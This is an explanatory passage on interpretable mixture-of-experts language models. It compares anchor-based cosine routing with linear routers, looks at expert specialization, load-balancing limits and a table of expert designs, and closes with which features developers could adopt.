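A router might be easier to understand if it compared tokens with experts directly. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave each expert an anchor, which is a learned vector. The router selects the experts whose anchors are closest in direction to the token's vector.

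Ternovtsii and Bilak compared this router with an ordinary linear one in models with 256 experts per layer, using three training runs for each setup. Perplexity was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 with the linear router under one training schedule, and 12.52 and 12.57 under another. A measure of how closely related each expert's main tokens were in meaning differed by only 0.001 between the routers but by about 0.036 between the schedules, in favour of starting with one expert per token and moving to four later. They therefore credit the training recipe for specialization, not the type of router.

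They still prefer anchors because each routing decision is based on a visible similarity. But a linear router's score is also a product of two vectors, which researchers can inspect in much the same way. Seeing the similarity also doesn't guarantee that the reason for a routing decision is understandable. In their example sentence, "film" goes mainly to an expert for words such as "film" and "movie", but "positive" goes to one whose top tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah". Three language models classified 44 to 54 percent of the experts as specialized in syntax, such as punctuation or word endings, and only 18 to 37 percent as specialized in meaning.

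An independent researcher's status report, *Interpretable by Construction*, describes a design with many pools of single-neuron experts. The pools specialized in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations without being explicitly trained to. The report acknowledges that individual experts have not yet been shown to be monosemantic, that their causal roles are untested, and that the design might not be competitive at scale. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained for less than a day.

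A comment on the report explains how readable units can hide meanings in their combinations. One expert alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Ablating either expert would also affect the meaning "bird", which neither label mentions. Since up to 12 experts per layer can run for a token, the researcher proposes checking whether pairs are active together more often than chance predicts. That check could raise false alarms, because monosemantic experts for "surgery" and "anatomy" would also run together often. A better check would test whether the pair has an effect that neither expert has alone.

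### Comparison with cost-driven designs

| Design | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Where an expert writes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 704 | Entire output | Skips unselected experts |
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | 262,144 | 16 | Entire output | Runs all stored halves |
| MoE-X for chess | 8 | 2,048 | Entire output | Skips unselected experts |
| Semantic anchors | 256 | 256 | Entire output | Skips unselected experts |
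| Mixture of Wide Experts | 768 | 8 | One entry | Skips unselected experts |

The designs intended for readability vary widely in the number and size of their experts, and Gemma lies well within their range. Commercial models are also moving towards more experts, and Kimi K3 has 896 per layer. Herbst and colleagues got their best labels from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which its developers did not design for interpretation. Nobody has scored Monet's experts in the same way, so it is unclear how far Qwen3 falls short of a purpose-built design.

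Load balancing is an obstacle for both kinds of design. Concepts differ greatly in frequency, so experts can't each handle one concept and all be used equally often. If a layer selects 8 of 128 experts, perfect balance gives every expert one token in 16. Commas might be common enough to nearly fill one expert's share, but an expert for U.S. states would have to handle other topics too. Monet balances the use of its halves but adds a penalty when no half clearly has the highest score for a token. Ternovtsii and Bilak penalize an expert only if its average probability leaves a range of 0.05 to 0.40 percent. An equal share is 0.39 percent, close to the upper limit, so at most about 1 expert in 37 could stay at the lower limit without pushing others above the upper one.

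### What developers could adopt

Using ReLU inside experts seems to be the change with the fewest drawbacks. MoE-X predicted chess moves as well as a standard MoE, and Nemotron 3 Nano already uses squared ReLU in its experts. Balancing the load over the global batch adds little overhead and improved predictions in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Starting with one expert per token had no consistent effect on perplexity, but Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this only in small models, with at most about 295 million parameters.

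Other features would remove much of the benefit of routing. Monet's shared halves save memory but not computation. Mixture of Wide Experts gives each expert its own output entry, and doing so lost most of a standard MoE's advantage in prediction.

Making a frontier model weight-sparse would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues propose training a separate sparse model, bridged to the frontier model, on only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. They also suggest combining sparse weights with experts, so that a model could have more nonzero weights but use only some of them for each token. A bridged model would take less compute than a sparse frontier model, but developers would have to train one for every model they wanted to explain, and it would cover only the behaviours they had chosen.
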